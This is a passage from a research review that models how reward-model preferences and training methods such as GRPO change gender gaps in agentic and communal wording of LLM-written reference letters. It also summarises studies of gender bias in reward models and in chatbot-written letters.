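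The percentages move by different amounts because a share near 0% or 100% has less room to change. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive that, for any trait an answer either has or lacks, the change in the trait's share $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.09 for the men in the example and 0.1275 for the women, so a weak preference moves the women's share about 1.4 times as far as the men's. The paper is about chatbots that agree with users' mistakes, but the same algebra applies here.

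Whether a preference for wording widens or narrows the gap depends on how agentic the chatbot's letters already are. If 15% of the sentences in its letters for men were agentic, and 10% in its letters for women, a fourfold preference for agentic wording would widen the gap from 5 to 10.6 percentage points. In general, a preference that applies equally to men and women widens the gap when it moves both shares toward 50% and narrows it when it moves them toward 0% or 100%.

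Whether training widens or narrows the gap also depends on how the gap is measured. In a ten-sentence letter, the woman at first gets half a communal sentence more than the man. This difference grows to about one sentence after training that favors communal wording and shrinks to 0.15 after training that favors agentic wording. The ratio moves in the opposite direction. The woman's letter starts with 1.5 times as many communal sentences as the man's, and the ratio falls to 1.34 when the reward favors communal wording and rises to 1.56 when it favors agentic wording. For a reader comparing two letters, the difference in sentences is probably the better guide, since 0.15 of a sentence is hard to notice. Wan and Chang's variance measure exaggerates the change because it depends on the square of the gap, so it becomes 4.5 times as large when the gap slightly more than doubles.

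The gap also doesn't measure how communal the two letters are overall. With the fourfold communal preference, the man's letter goes from one communal sentence in ten to about three in ten, and the woman's from 1.5 in ten to about four in ten. If an employer wants evidence of leadership, both applicants may be worse off, and the woman more so.

Making the reward model fair does not necessarily prevent these effects. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) proves that fairness constraints on a reward model carry over to the policy it trains. Those constraints concern how well the reward model reproduces people's choices for each group. A reward model that favors communal wording equally for men and women can meet them, but the agency gap in the example would still double.

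### A preference that depends on gender

To describe a gender-dependent preference, let agentic wording earn $u + v/2$ in a letter about a man and $u - v/2$ in a letter about a woman. The uniform part is *u*, and *v* is the difference between the genders. Subtracting one log-odds from the other gives

$$\text{log-odds gap after training} = \text{log-odds gap before} + \beta v$$

The uniform part cancels out, so under the formula only the gender-dependent part changes the log-odds gap.

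Suppose that *u* is zero and that the reward multiplies the odds of an agentic sentence by 1.5 for men and divides them by 1.5 for women. The shares in the invented example become 93.1% for men and 79.1% for women, and the agency gap grows from 5 to 14 points. The fourfold uniform preference widened the gap less, despite its much larger factor. A negative *v* has the opposite effect. Dividing the men's odds by 1.26 and multiplying the women's by 1.26 would bring both shares to 87.7% and close the gap.

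The two parts can also mask each other. If a reward model has this gender-dependent preference and also a fourfold uniform preference for agentic wording, the shares become 98.2% and 93.8%. The gap falls from 5 to 4.4 percentage points, so an auditor who looked only at percentage points might call the training a small success, even though the log-odds gap rose from 0.46 to 1.27.

Uniform and gender-specific preferences differ most in their effects when there is no penalty. Xiao and colleagues consider two answers, where people prefer the first by 51% to 49%, and show that a policy trained only to maximize reward would give the first answer every time. In letters, a slight uniform preference would then make every sentence agentic or every sentence communal, leaving no gap between men and women. A slight preference for agentic wording about men and communal wording about women would produce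 a gap of 100 points.

A reward model may also score every letter about a man a little higher, whatever its wording. This does not affect what the policy learns to write, because training compares answers to the same prompt and all of them get the same bonus. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this flat bonus from a preference for different kinds of answers depending on whether the prompt names a woman or a man. The paper makes the distinction for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method. In GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides the result by the spread of the scores. The subtraction removes the flat bonus but not the preference. Demir and colleagues found signs of both in a public reward model.

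The researchers also tested whether training passes such a preference on to the policy. They first trained a small model on 10,000 conversations that mention no people, then used GRPO on pairs of prompts that differed only in gender or race. To compare the answers, they swapped the gender or race words in the answers to one prompt and scored them as answers to the other. At the start, these swapped answers scored about the same as the answers written for that prompt. After training, they scored lower, so the policy had learned to write differently for the two groups in ways that the reward model favored. Other models used as judges also rated the trained policy as less even-handed, including in how much capability and agency its answers assumed. The study didn't count agentic and communal sentences, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the resulting agency gap would be.

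### Scoring letters that people wrote

A model that favors certain wording can also score existing letters, for example to shorten a list of applicants. In this use, it only determines which letters pass and doesn't change their wording.

In another invented example, the agentic share averages 0.60 in letters about men and 0.55 in letters about women. Both shares are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15. An employer's model scores letters by this share and passes those above 0.79. This cut-off is 1.27 standard deviations above the men's average and 1.60 above the women's, so about 10.3% of the men's letters and 5.5% of the women's pass. With equal numbers of male and female applicants, women would make up 35% of those who pass, even though the model does not use gender to score the letters.

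The ratio between the two pass rates depends on how selective the employer is:

| Cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50.0% | 36.9% | 1.4 |
| 0.79 | 10.3% | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| 0.90 | 2.3% | 1.0% | 2.3 |

A small difference between men's and women's averages becomes a large ratio in the tail of the distribution. Adding other criteria would reduce that ratio. If the employer gave equal weight to wording and to an unrelated quality that is equally distributed among men and women, and still passed 10.3% of the men, the women's pass rate would rise to 6.7%.

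A uniform preference for agentic wording therefore shrinks the agency gap in letters from a chatbot that already writes mostly agentic sentences, but it puts women at a disadvantage when people's own letters compete for places. If the model favored communal wording to the same degree, women would have the higher pass rate instead. A company that used one reward model for both purposes could narrow the gap in one product and create one in the other.

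The flat bonus, which is harmless in training, also matters here because letters about men now compete with letters about women. If every letter about a man scored 0.05 higher, a third of a standard deviation, the men's pass rate at the 0.79 cut-off would rise from 10.3% to 17.5%.

An employer would probably ask a chatbot to assess letters rather than use a reward model directly. The formula for the trained policy does not show whether a chatbot judges letters by the same preferences that shaped its writing, so this would have to be tested separately.

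### Job advertisements

A job advertisement usually doesn't describe a particular person, so it has no agency gap to calculate. Training with a preference for agentic wording makes advertisements more agentic, but men and women see the same ones, so any gendered effect must come from a difference in how men and women respond.

In an invented example, 10% of the men who see an advertisement apply, whatever its wording. Among women, 10% apply if the wording is communal and 8% if it is agentic. If half the advertisements are agentic, women are 47.4% of the applicants. A fourfold preference for agentic wording raises the agentic share from 50% to 80%, and the women's share of applicants falls to 45.7%. If men and women responded alike, even a hundredfold preference would not change the women's share. The size of the effect therefore depends on how men and women respond to the wording, which studies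 of job advertisements have tried to measure.

An occupation can imply a gender even when a text names none, so a gender-dependent preference can still affect the text's score indirectly. A reward model might favor communal wording in advertisements for nurses and agentic wording in advertisements for engineers. This could reflect the work itself or a stereotype about who does it, and the scores alone would not show which.

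### What the calculations assume

The examples assume that the policy chooses each sentence independently and receives a separate reward for it, but real reward models score a whole letter. If that score is the sum of the sentence scores, the calculation still holds. If it is closer to an average, each sentence counts for less. In a letter of ten sentences, a fourfold preference would shrink to a factor of 1.15 per sentence, and the agency gap would grow from 5 to only 5.5 points instead of 10.6. Sentences also influence each other, since a letter that opens warmly is likely to continue warmly.

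The calculations also assume that *k* is the same for men and women when the reward model's scores do not depend on gender. This requires the agentic sentences about men and women to be similar in kind. If those about men mostly describe leadership and those about women mostly describe hard work, a reward model that scores leadership higher than hard work would raise the men's odds more, widening the log-odds gap without any gender-dependent preference.

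The average score also does not always predict which wording training will favor. Shapira and colleagues show that a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the direction of the change when β is large. Suppose that every communal sentence scores 1, while 90% of agentic sentences score 0 and 10% score 4. The communal sentences have the higher average, and training slightly favors them when β is 0.25. But when β is 1, training multiplies the odds of an agentic sentence by 2.3.

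A more serious assumption is that training reaches the optimum the formula describes. Real training stops earlier, and some methods aim at a different optimum. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that GRPO is one of them. When a prompt has two possible answers and the groups are large, the result depends on which answer scores higher, but not on the size of the difference. Because GRPO divides by the spread of scores, it also pushes harder where one kind of answer is rare. If one treats each sentence as such a choice and sets the penalty in their formula to 2, a uniform communal preference lowers the invented chatbot's agentic shares from 90% and 85% to 66.4% and 60.6%. The gap grows only from 5 to 5.8 points, and the log-odds gap shrinks from 0.46 to 0.25. With a penalty of 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in one popular software library,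 less than 0.2% of the sentences would remain agentic for either gender.

A method that aims at the right optimum may still miss it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that under a weak penalty a policy tends to collapse onto a few outputs, because a language model learns one fixed answer more easily than a varied mixture of answers. A chatbot that collapsed in this way might put the same stock phrases into every letter.

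Developers can also leave the policy unchanged and have a reward model pick the best of several drafts. If a chatbot drafts each sentence four times and the reward model always prefers a communal draft, the chosen draft is agentic only when all four are. This happens 65.6% of the time for men and 52.2% for women, a gap of 13.4 points. The direction matches the formula's prediction, but the log-odds gap rises to 0.56. A change in the log-odds gap therefore suggests, but does not prove, a gender-dependent preference. Scoring counterfactual pairs with the reward model is a more direct test.

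An experiment on agreement with users' mistakes supports the predicted direction. For each of many prompts, Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several new answers, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. No one seems to have run the same test with agentic and communal sentences.

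The examples hold only if a writer can change the wording of a letter without changing its quality. "She persuaded two hospitals to join" is both agentic and specific, and a reward model may score it highly because it is specific. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) offers a way to separate the two. It changes one feature of an answer at a time and compares how strongly people's choices and reward models' scores follow that feature. The facts also limit how far a letter's wording can change, since a chatbot can't honestly replace an applicant's achievements with kindness that no one observed.

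Under these assumptions, and if letters about men start out more agentic than letters about women, each kind of preference leads to different predictions:

| Preference of the reward model | Letters a trained chatbot writes | People's letters, scored against a cut-off | Job advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic wording, equally for everyone | Log-odds gap unchanged; gap in points shrinks if letters are mostly agentic, grows at first if they are mostly communal | More men pass | More agentic; effect depends on readers |
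| Communal wording, equally for everyone | Log-odds gap unchanged; gap in points grows at first if letters are mostly agentic, shrinks if they are mostly communal | More women pass | More communal; effect depends on readers |
| Agentic wording, more for men than for women | Log-odds gap widens; gap in points may still shrink | Of two identical agentic letters, the man's gains more from its wording | No direct effect unless the job implies a gender |
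| Agentic wording, more for women than for men | Log-odds gap narrows and may reverse | Of two identical agentic letters, the woman's gains more from its wording | No direct effect unless the job implies a gender |
| Flat bonus for every text about a man | No effect | More men pass | No effect |

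## How reward models respond to the gender of the person described

Under the formula for the trained policy, a reward model changes the log-odds gap between men and women only if its preferences depend on gender. At least one public reward model has such preferences, ranking the same answers slightly differently depending on whether the prompt mentions a man or a woman. Most of the other public reward models tested favor sentences that fit gender stereotypes. No one has yet tested whether reward models prefer different kinds of praise for men and for women.

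### The same answer under two prompts

The clearest way to test for an effect of gender is to keep the answer fixed and change only the gender in the prompt. Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in gender (female or male) or race (black or white), mostly from health questions and everyday requests to chatbots. A language model then labeled each pair by whether the difference should change the answer. For example, a man and a woman who ask about mortgages should get the same explanation, but requests for notable female and male filmmakers need different lists. The main tests used the 1,737 pairs labeled as needing the same answer.

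A small language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers kept the answers that contained no words like "she" or "mother", which they would have had to change for the other prompt. A public Skywork reward model built on Qwen3 then scored each answer twice, once under the prompt it was written for and once under the other prompt in the pair. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in score must come from the prompt:

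| | Gender (male minus female prompt) | Race (white minus black prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in score | 0.236 | 0.243 |
| Average size of the difference, ignoring direction | 0.437 | 0.508 |
| Comparisons in which the male or white prompt scored higher | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| Average difference for answers to the male or white prompt | 0.379 | 0.331 |
| Average difference for answers to the female or black prompt | 0.088 | 0.153 |

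Even answers written for the woman's prompt scored slightly higher when paired with the man's prompt. Demir and colleagues split the result into two parts. The average of the last two rows is a flat bonus for male or white prompts, about 0.24 for both gender and race. Half the difference between those rows is an "own-prompt bonus" for answers paired with the prompt they were written for, about 0.15 for gender and 0.09 for race.

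The flat bonus for the man's prompt is hard to interpret, because a reward model's scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale. But the man's prompt scored higher in almost three quarters of the comparisons, so the bonus isn't random. If the same held for reference letters, an employer who ranked applicants by these scores would favor men.

The own-prompt bonus is a gender-dependent preference. Switching from the woman's prompt to the man's raised the score of answers written for the man's prompt by 0.379, but the score of answers written for the woman's prompt by only 0.088. The difference of 0.291 corresponds to *v* in the previous section. With β at 1, it would multiply the men-to-women odds ratio for writing the kind of answer typical for men by 1.34.

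The averages don't show what is typical for men. The answers contained no gendered words, so they must have differed in content or tone, perhaps in how much they stressed leadership or relationships, or just as easily in how much technical detail they gave. The result comes from a single reward model.

### What GRPO cancels and what it keeps

GRPO's subtraction of the average score removes a flat bonus but not a different ranking of answers. The table shows this for two invented drafts of a reference letter, whose scores have a spread of 0.2:

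| | Agentic draft, man | Communal draft, man | Agentic draft, woman | Communal draft, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with a flat bonus of 0.24 for men | 1.24 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| After GRPO | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Scores with the opposite ranking for women | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| After GRPO | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

If a reward model favors agentic language regardless of the applicant's gender, training pushes the policy toward agentic letters for both the man and the woman. If it favors agentic language for men and communal language for women, training pushes the policy toward an agentic letter for the man and a communal one for the woman, and no step in the procedure compares the two letters.

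A third possibility is that the reward model ranks the agentic draft first for both applicants but by a smaller margin for the woman. With only two drafts, GRPO would rescale both margins to the same size and the difference would disappear. Real groups are larger, and their drafts vary in many other ways that also add to the spread of rewards. A weaker preference then produces a weaker training signal, and some of the difference between men and women remains.

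### What training did to the answers

In the experiment by Demir and colleagues, a policy trained with GRPO learned to write differently for the two groups, as the previous section described. The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model from Alibaba. The researchers first tuned it on text with no people in it, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO on the pairs that call for the same answer, using the Skywork reward model.

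Ordinary GRPO also did worst on two existing bias tests. One of them, DiscrimEval, uses 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and measures how much gender or race affects how likely the model is to answer yes. The gap was larger after ordinary GRPO than after any of the modified versions tested. However, ordinary GRPO appeared harmless on BBQ, a well-known set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, so a developer who relied on BBQ alone would have missed the problem.

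Three language models also graded the written answers from 0 to 4 on four criteria:

- Would the core advice stay the same if the person's gender or race were different?
- Does the answer presuppose the same capability, agency and sophistication as it would for a person whose group is not given?
- Are warmth, formality, directness and hedging consistent across groups?
- Does the answer avoid unrequested remarks about gender or race?

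Ordinary GRPO lowered the scores on all four questions, even though the reward model rated the answers as more helpful. The question about capability and agency is the closest to the subject of reference letters, but it measures what an answer assumes about someone, such as whether she can follow a technical explanation, rather than whether a letter praises her leadership. Its result is also the least robust of the four. In further runs that included prompts for which the answers should differ, the capability score stayed near its maximum regardless of training method.

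Each grader saw one answer at a time and had to imagine the answer to the other prompt, so graders could miss a pattern that appears only across many letters. Their agreement beyond chance was only fair, partly because most scores were close to the maximum.

Some of the printed examples resemble familiar stereotypes. After ordinary GRPO, the policy's answer to a question about the schooling of male chefs described a typical educational path, while its answer to the same question about female chefs was that women excel in plant-based cooking. One modified version's answer about the role of a female change-management executive was that women do this job well because they listen better, empathize more and pay more attention to relationships. The matching answer about a male executive was that success depends on skill and not on gender. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate failures,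 so the examples don't show how common such answers are.

### Four corrections

Demir and colleagues tried four ways of changing the training so that the two prompts in a pair would lead to similar answers:

- Response Matching penalizes the policy when it gives the next word different probabilities under the two prompts. It also penalizes harmless differences, such as a pronoun.
- Reward Symmetrization swaps the gendered words in an answer, scores the new version under the other prompt and averages the two scores. An answer with scores of 10 and 2 still beats one with 5 and 5, although it depends far more on gender.
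- Reward Expectation Matching penalizes a difference between the average scores for the two prompts. It can mistake a flat bonus for a difference in the answers, and would then push the policy to write lower-scoring answers for men.
- Transformed Reward Expectation Matching compares both sets of answers under the same prompt, after swapping the gendered words, so that a flat bonus cancels out.

The last method adds a penalty that is zero when answers written for one person would score just as well for the other:

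$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(E[r(x,y)] - E[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E[r(x',y')] - E[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

Here *x* and *x′* are the prompts about a woman and a man, *y* and *y′* are the answers to them, τ swaps the gendered words, and *E* is the average over the policy's answers.

This method received the best grades and reached about the same reward as ordinary GRPO on prompts that mention no one. Its remaining failures were mostly unnecessary disclaimers. Response Matching did well on the yes-or-no decisions but much worse in free text, where its answers to the two prompts began alike and then diverged.

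None of the four methods made the model as even-handed as it was before training. With the best method, answers still scored 0.41 to 0.97 higher than answers swapped in from the other prompt, compared with almost no difference before training. When the researchers added prompts for which the answers should differ, the gap on the yes-or-no decisions grew as large with this method as with ordinary GRPO. The policy trained with this method also did worse than the ordinary GRPO policy on questions where treating the groups differently is correct.

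Applying the method to reference letters would take some extra work. The program that swaps gendered words handles "she", "mother" and "Ms.", but it doesn't change first names. It also changes the gender of everyone in the text, including a colleague mentioned in passing.

### Stereotypes and pronouns

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested many more reward models, though less directly, with two older sets of sentences. In one of them, StereoSet, each sentence about someone has one continuation that fits a stereotype and another that contradicts it. An invented example is "My sister runs a company," followed by either "She worries about hurting people's feelings" or "She fires people without a second thought."

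On the 242 pairs about gender, 12 of 16 dedicated reward models gave the stereotypical continuation the higher score significantly more often than the alternative, and none showed the reverse tendency. The five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined closely scored the stereotypical continuation higher in 52% to 67% of pairs. Most of these models had the opposite tendency for race and religion, so an overall bias score near zero hid the tendency on gender.

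The second set, WinoGender, changes only the pronoun in a sentence such as "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash." Six of the 16 reward models favored "he", four favored "she", and six had no clear preference. ArmoRM, one of the six with no clear preference, had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes among the five models in the close study.

The results disagree mainly because the tests vary different things. StereoSet fixes the person's gender and varies the description, while WinoGender does the reverse. Suppose a reward model scores "he" higher for technicians and "she" higher for nurses by the same amount. These preferences would cancel out in WinoGender's overall result, which combines 60 occupations, but the model could still favor stereotypes on StereoSet. Also, in half of the WinoGender pairs, the pronoun refers to someone else, such as the customer,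 rather than the person with the occupation.

WinoGender is also much noisier than StereoSet. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored the same sentences with a different batch size, which should change nothing, 2% to 20% of the WinoGender decisions flipped, compared with 0.2% to 4.3% on StereoSet. After an instruction to complete the sentence was added, one Skywork model preferred "he" in 61% of pairs, down from 73%.

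StereoSet is the more relevant test for reference letters because the user has already given the applicant's gender, and the chatbot generates the description. A preference for one pronoun matters more when the chatbot makes up the person, such as an unnamed engineer in a training manual.

StereoSet can't prove that a preference depends on gender, because it doesn't offer the same two continuations for a person of the other gender. A reward model that prefers considerate people of either sex would choose the stereotype for the sister who runs a company and reject the stereotype for a brother. Such cases would cancel out only if the dataset were balanced. Reward models may also favor stereotypical sentences because they may be more common in ordinary text. The result for 12 of 16 models makes a gender-dependent preference likely but doesn't measure it.

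*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), an earlier study, found less agreement between models. It tested seven older reward models on StereoSet and BBQ and found social biases in them, but different models favored different stereotypes. Each item had three possible answers, one of which was irrelevant or declined to take a side, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of Ghazaryan and Dönmez.

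Choosing a top-ranked reward model doesn't solve the problem. Across 24 models, the RewardBench score had practically no correlation with the size of the pronoun preference (−0.09). Its correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37, which is not statistically significant and mostly reflects a difference between two types of model. Among dedicated reward models, that correlation was 0.18, also not significant. Higher-ranked models avoided stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52) more often, but the base-model family explains much of that.

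Avoiding stereotypes can also lead a reward model to favor irrelevant text. OffsetBias, a reward model trained on data meant to remove biases, favored neither "he" nor "she". It still leaned toward gender stereotypes on StereoSet, and in 69% of all StereoSet pairs it scored an irrelevant sentence above a stereotypical one that fit the context. A developer who used it to choose between drafts of letters might get ones that avoid clichés about women but leave out relevant facts.

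### The writer's gender and the user's gender

Other studies vary the gender of someone other than the person described, and their results can look like contradictions. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on public preference data and then put "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of identical answers. The reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on data from a Reddit legal advice forum scored the woman's version higher about 90% of the time. It also scored both versions higher than the answer without a prefix. Reward models built on six other base models were also strongly sensitive to the prefixes.

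Answers attributed to a woman score higher here, whereas the male prompts scored higher in the study by Demir and colleagues. However, the prefix gives the gender of the person who wrote the answer, not of the person who asked for it or whom it describes, so a reward model could favor advice from women and still give higher scores to answers for men.

A win rate of 90% also shows that a preference is consistent but doesn't measure its size. When Kumar and colleagues attached the man's prefix to the better of two different answers and the woman's to the worse one, the reward model's accuracy fell from 79% to about 70%. Most differences in quality therefore outweighed the prefix. The researchers report that augmenting the training data reduced the effect.

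Reward models could also be biased because they learn men's tastes more than women's, or the reverse. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared nine reward models with the choices of users from around the world. The gap in agreement between the best-matched and worst-matched gender groups was 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points, and was statistically significant for four of the nine models. The gap between religious groups was 7.8 to 16.1 points, though a gap between extremes tends to be wider when there are more groups. These figures suggest that reward models match men's and women's preferences about equally well. The models could still learn a stereotype that men and women share, and the polls on agency and communion suggest that men and women largely do share such stereotypes.

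Most of these tests compare only men and women. Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, asked language models trained directly on preference pairs to continue sentences in which someone discloses a gender identity. Before instruction tuning or preference training, a Llama model with 13 billion parameters wrote negative text about transgender and nonbinary people 3.9 percentage points more often than about people described simply as men or women. Instruction tuning raised the gap to 12.3 points and preference training then raised it to 13.1, so preference training accounts for little of the increase in this model.

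For applicants who use "they", the pronoun can affect the score. Eurus, one of the reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested, scored "they" above "she" in 83% of pairs and above "he" in 86%. Developers rarely publish tests of this kind. Ovalle and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 15 leading families of chatbots and found that only the documentation for Anthropic's Claude models described a test for bias in the preferences used for training.

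### Rewards that change pictures of women

Research on image generators shows more clearly what happens when a system is optimized for a biased reward. Image reward models score how attractive a picture is or how well it matches a prompt. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used several of these models to improve pictures step by step. They left the image generator unchanged and adjusted only the random noise from which it builds a picture, so the experiment is more like searching for the best output than training a policy.

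Some of the prompts asked for ordinary scenes, such as a woman riding a bike or a man holding a book. PickScore is a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures. Optimizing for it raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men, though nothing in the prompts called for either change.

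Other prompts named an occupation but no gender. The researchers started with pictures of women and adjusted them to score higher on a reward model. With the reward model ImageReward, a classifier labeled more than 39% of the final pictures as men. This shift could also change how an organization's illustrations portray its leaders or nurses, but it has no direct counterpart in a letter about a named applicant.

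Abdel Magid and colleagues also came close to testing agency and communion. They had reward models score matched pictures of men and women against prompts that included agentic adjectives such as "powerful" and "competitive", communal ones such as "friendly" and "sincere", and many occupations. On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender differences named occupations. Personality adjectives seem to have mattered less, although the count also depends on how many prompts of each kind there were. For occupations, scores tended to favor the gender that makes up most of the workforce. Gender differences were smaller for pictures with more context, such as a uniform or a workplace.

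If text reward models behave similarly, the applicant's occupation could affect a letter's score more than the choice between "driven" and "caring". Details about the applicant's work might also reduce the influence of gender. Both possibilities are reasons to test letters that cover several occupations and contain realistic amounts of detail.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies measures whether reward models favor agentic or communal wording in letters about men and women. An experiment that did would need one part to score sentences and another to train a policy.

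For the first part, a researcher would write requests for reference letters in pairs that differ only in the applicant's gender. Each request would have an agentic and a communal sentence, matched in length, certainty and enthusiasm, and the reward model would score all four combinations. An invented result might look like this:

| Letter about | Agentic sentence | Communal sentence | Difference |
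|---|---|---|---|
| A man | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A woman | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

The average of the two differences, 0.4, is the uniform preference *u*. Subtracting the woman's difference from the man's gives the gender-dependent part:

$$v = \big[r(x_m,A_m) - r(x_m,C_m)\big] - \big[r(x_w,A_w) - r(x_w,C_w)\big] = 0.2$$

Here *m* and *w* stand for the man and the woman, and *A* and *C* for the agentic and the communal sentence. A bonus for men that is the same for both sentences cancels out. StereoSet can't separate *u* from *v* this way because it lacks two of the four scores.

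The test would need many names for each gender, since a name also suggests age, ethnicity and class. It should cover male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations, as well as letters that use "they". The researcher should also score some sentences twice to learn how much the results vary by chance. If the standard deviation of *v* across sets of sentences were 0.5, then 400 independent sets would determine its average to within about 0.05.

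For the second part, the researcher would train two copies of the same policy to write letters from fixed lists of facts about applicants. The first copy would use the reward model's ordinary scores. The second would use the average of each letter's score and the score of the same letter with the applicant's gender swapped, as in Reward Symmetrization. In the invented example, averaging gives the agentic sentence 1.85 and the communal sentence 1.45 for both applicants, so *v* becomes zero while *u* remains 0.4.

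The researcher would then compare the agency gap in letters from the two copies and the untrained policy, in both percentage points and log-odds. The change in the second copy would show the effect of the uniform preference, and the difference between the two copies would show what the gender-dependent preference adds. People who don't know the applicant's gender should check a sample of the sentence labels, in case the classifier treats men and women differently. The training runs by Demir and colleagues took about 30 hours each on three graphics processors, so a university laboratory could probably afford the experiment.

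## Recommendation letters and evaluations written by language models

No one has measured how training with a reward model changes the wording of reference letters, but researchers have audited letters written by finished chatbots since 2023. Most early audits found slightly more agentic language about men than about women. Two audits from 2026 found no such difference. Newer models may write more even-handedly, but the 2026 audits also gave the models more information about each applicant and counted words instead of classifying sentences.

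### The first audit of ChatGPT's letters

In one of two experiments in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT only a name, a gender, an age and an occupation, for example "Kelly, a 22 year old female student at UCLA." The resulting 120 letters were too few to compare single words, so the researchers counted words from nine lists. The odds of an agentic word were 1.18 times as high in letters about men as in letters about women, and the odds of a communal word were 0.91 times as high. If a 300-word letter about a woman contained six agentic words, the matching letter about a man would contain about seven. Words about ability and leadership were more common in letters about men, but by less than 10%, and words about professionalism did not differ. With so few letters, ratios this close to 1 could easily be due to chance.

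The larger experiment was closer to how people use chatbots. Wan and colleagues took biographies from Wikipedia and made a male and a female version of each by changing the name and the gendered words. They then asked ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers had built from Meta's LLaMA, for a letter based on each version. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 usable letters and Alpaca wrote 4,228. A classifier labeled each sentence in the letters as agentic or communal.

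Letters about men had a higher share of agentic sentences than letters about women, with a *t* statistic of 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca. Chance would almost never produce values this high, but they are high partly because there were many letters. If half the letters were about men, the difference was about 0.27 standard deviations for ChatGPT and 0.26 for Alpaca, which means that a random letter about a man would be more agentic than a random letter about a woman about 58% of the time.

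The classifier was also unreliable. When Wan and Chang later tested it on their own labeled sentences, it got only 66% right. Their better classifier classified 57.5% of the sentences in these letters as agentic for men and 55.2% for women, a gap of 2.3 percentage points, or about one sentence in 43.

The examples that Wan and colleagues picked by hand suggest a much larger difference. Given the same biography, ChatGPT called a woman "great to work with" and a man "a standout in the industry." Their word counts fit gender stereotypes less neatly. The ten adjectives most typical of ChatGPT's letters about men include "humble", "generous" and "kind", and the ten nouns most typical of its letters about women include "trailblazer".

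### Details the models invented

Wan and colleagues also asked whether the bias is worse in the parts of a letter that a model makes up. To find these parts, they used a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and counted a sentence as invented if it did not follow from the biography. They then compared the share of agentic sentences among the invented ones with the share in the full letters.

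In letters for women, the sentences that both ChatGPT and Alpaca invented were significantly less agentic than the full letters. Typical inventions described a woman as "a joy to work with" and a man as having "natural talent." Wan and colleagues conclude that the models amplify gender bias when they invent details.

Their test does not quite support that conclusion for agency. For men, they tested only whether the invented sentences were *more* agentic than the full letters, and the *p*-value was 1.00 for both models. In a one-sided test, a value that high means the difference clearly runs the other way, so the invented sentences about men were evidently less agentic too. A plausible explanation unrelated to gender is that a biography lists achievements, so sentences about achievements usually follow from it, while sentences about someone's cheerful manner usually don't. To show amplification,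 they would have to compare the agency gap between men and women in the invented sentences with the gap in the rest.

The distinction still matters for reward training, because a preference for agentic or communal wording would probably most affect the details a chatbot is free to choose.

### How the request changes the letter

Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, indicated gender to ChatGPT only through first names. They used the 100 most popular male and 100 most popular female names of the past century in the United States. In May and June 2023, research assistants typed each request into the public version of ChatGPT-3.5, starting a new session every time. Each of six requests produced one letter per name. Another 200 letters, for "James" and "Mary", brought the total to 1,400.

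The researchers counted words in 28 categories and registered their predictions in advance. They expected no gender differences in letters for a research position, and stereotypical differences in letters for awards. The results for their lists of agentic and communal words were:

| Letter for | Agentic words | Communal words |
|---|---|---|
| A research position | No difference | No difference |
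| A research position in Colorado | No difference | No difference |
| An early career award | More for men | No difference |
| An award for outstanding biological scientists | More for women | More for women |
| A kind colleague award | More for men | More for women |
| An award for hardworking and compassionate colleagues | More for women | More for women |

Communal words were more common for women in three of the six cases and never more common for men. Agentic words did not follow the stereotype, since men got more of them for two awards and women got more for two others. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT-3.5 may reproduce stereotypes about women more readily than stereotypes about men.

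The choice of names can also reverse the result. For the early career award, women's names received fewer agentic words than men's on average, but "Mary" received more than "James". An audit that used only these two names would have reached the opposite conclusion.

Some of the more consistent differences are hard to interpret. Letters about women contained more "social referents" in five of the six cases. Kaplan and colleagues give "family" and "friend" as examples, but the category also includes pronouns, which were often more frequent in letters about women. Using "she" instead of repeating the applicant's name doesn't necessarily make a letter more communal. Nearly every letter reached the maximum score for positive tone, so an expected difference could not appear, and the researchers dropped that measure.

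### Three models and three kinds of text

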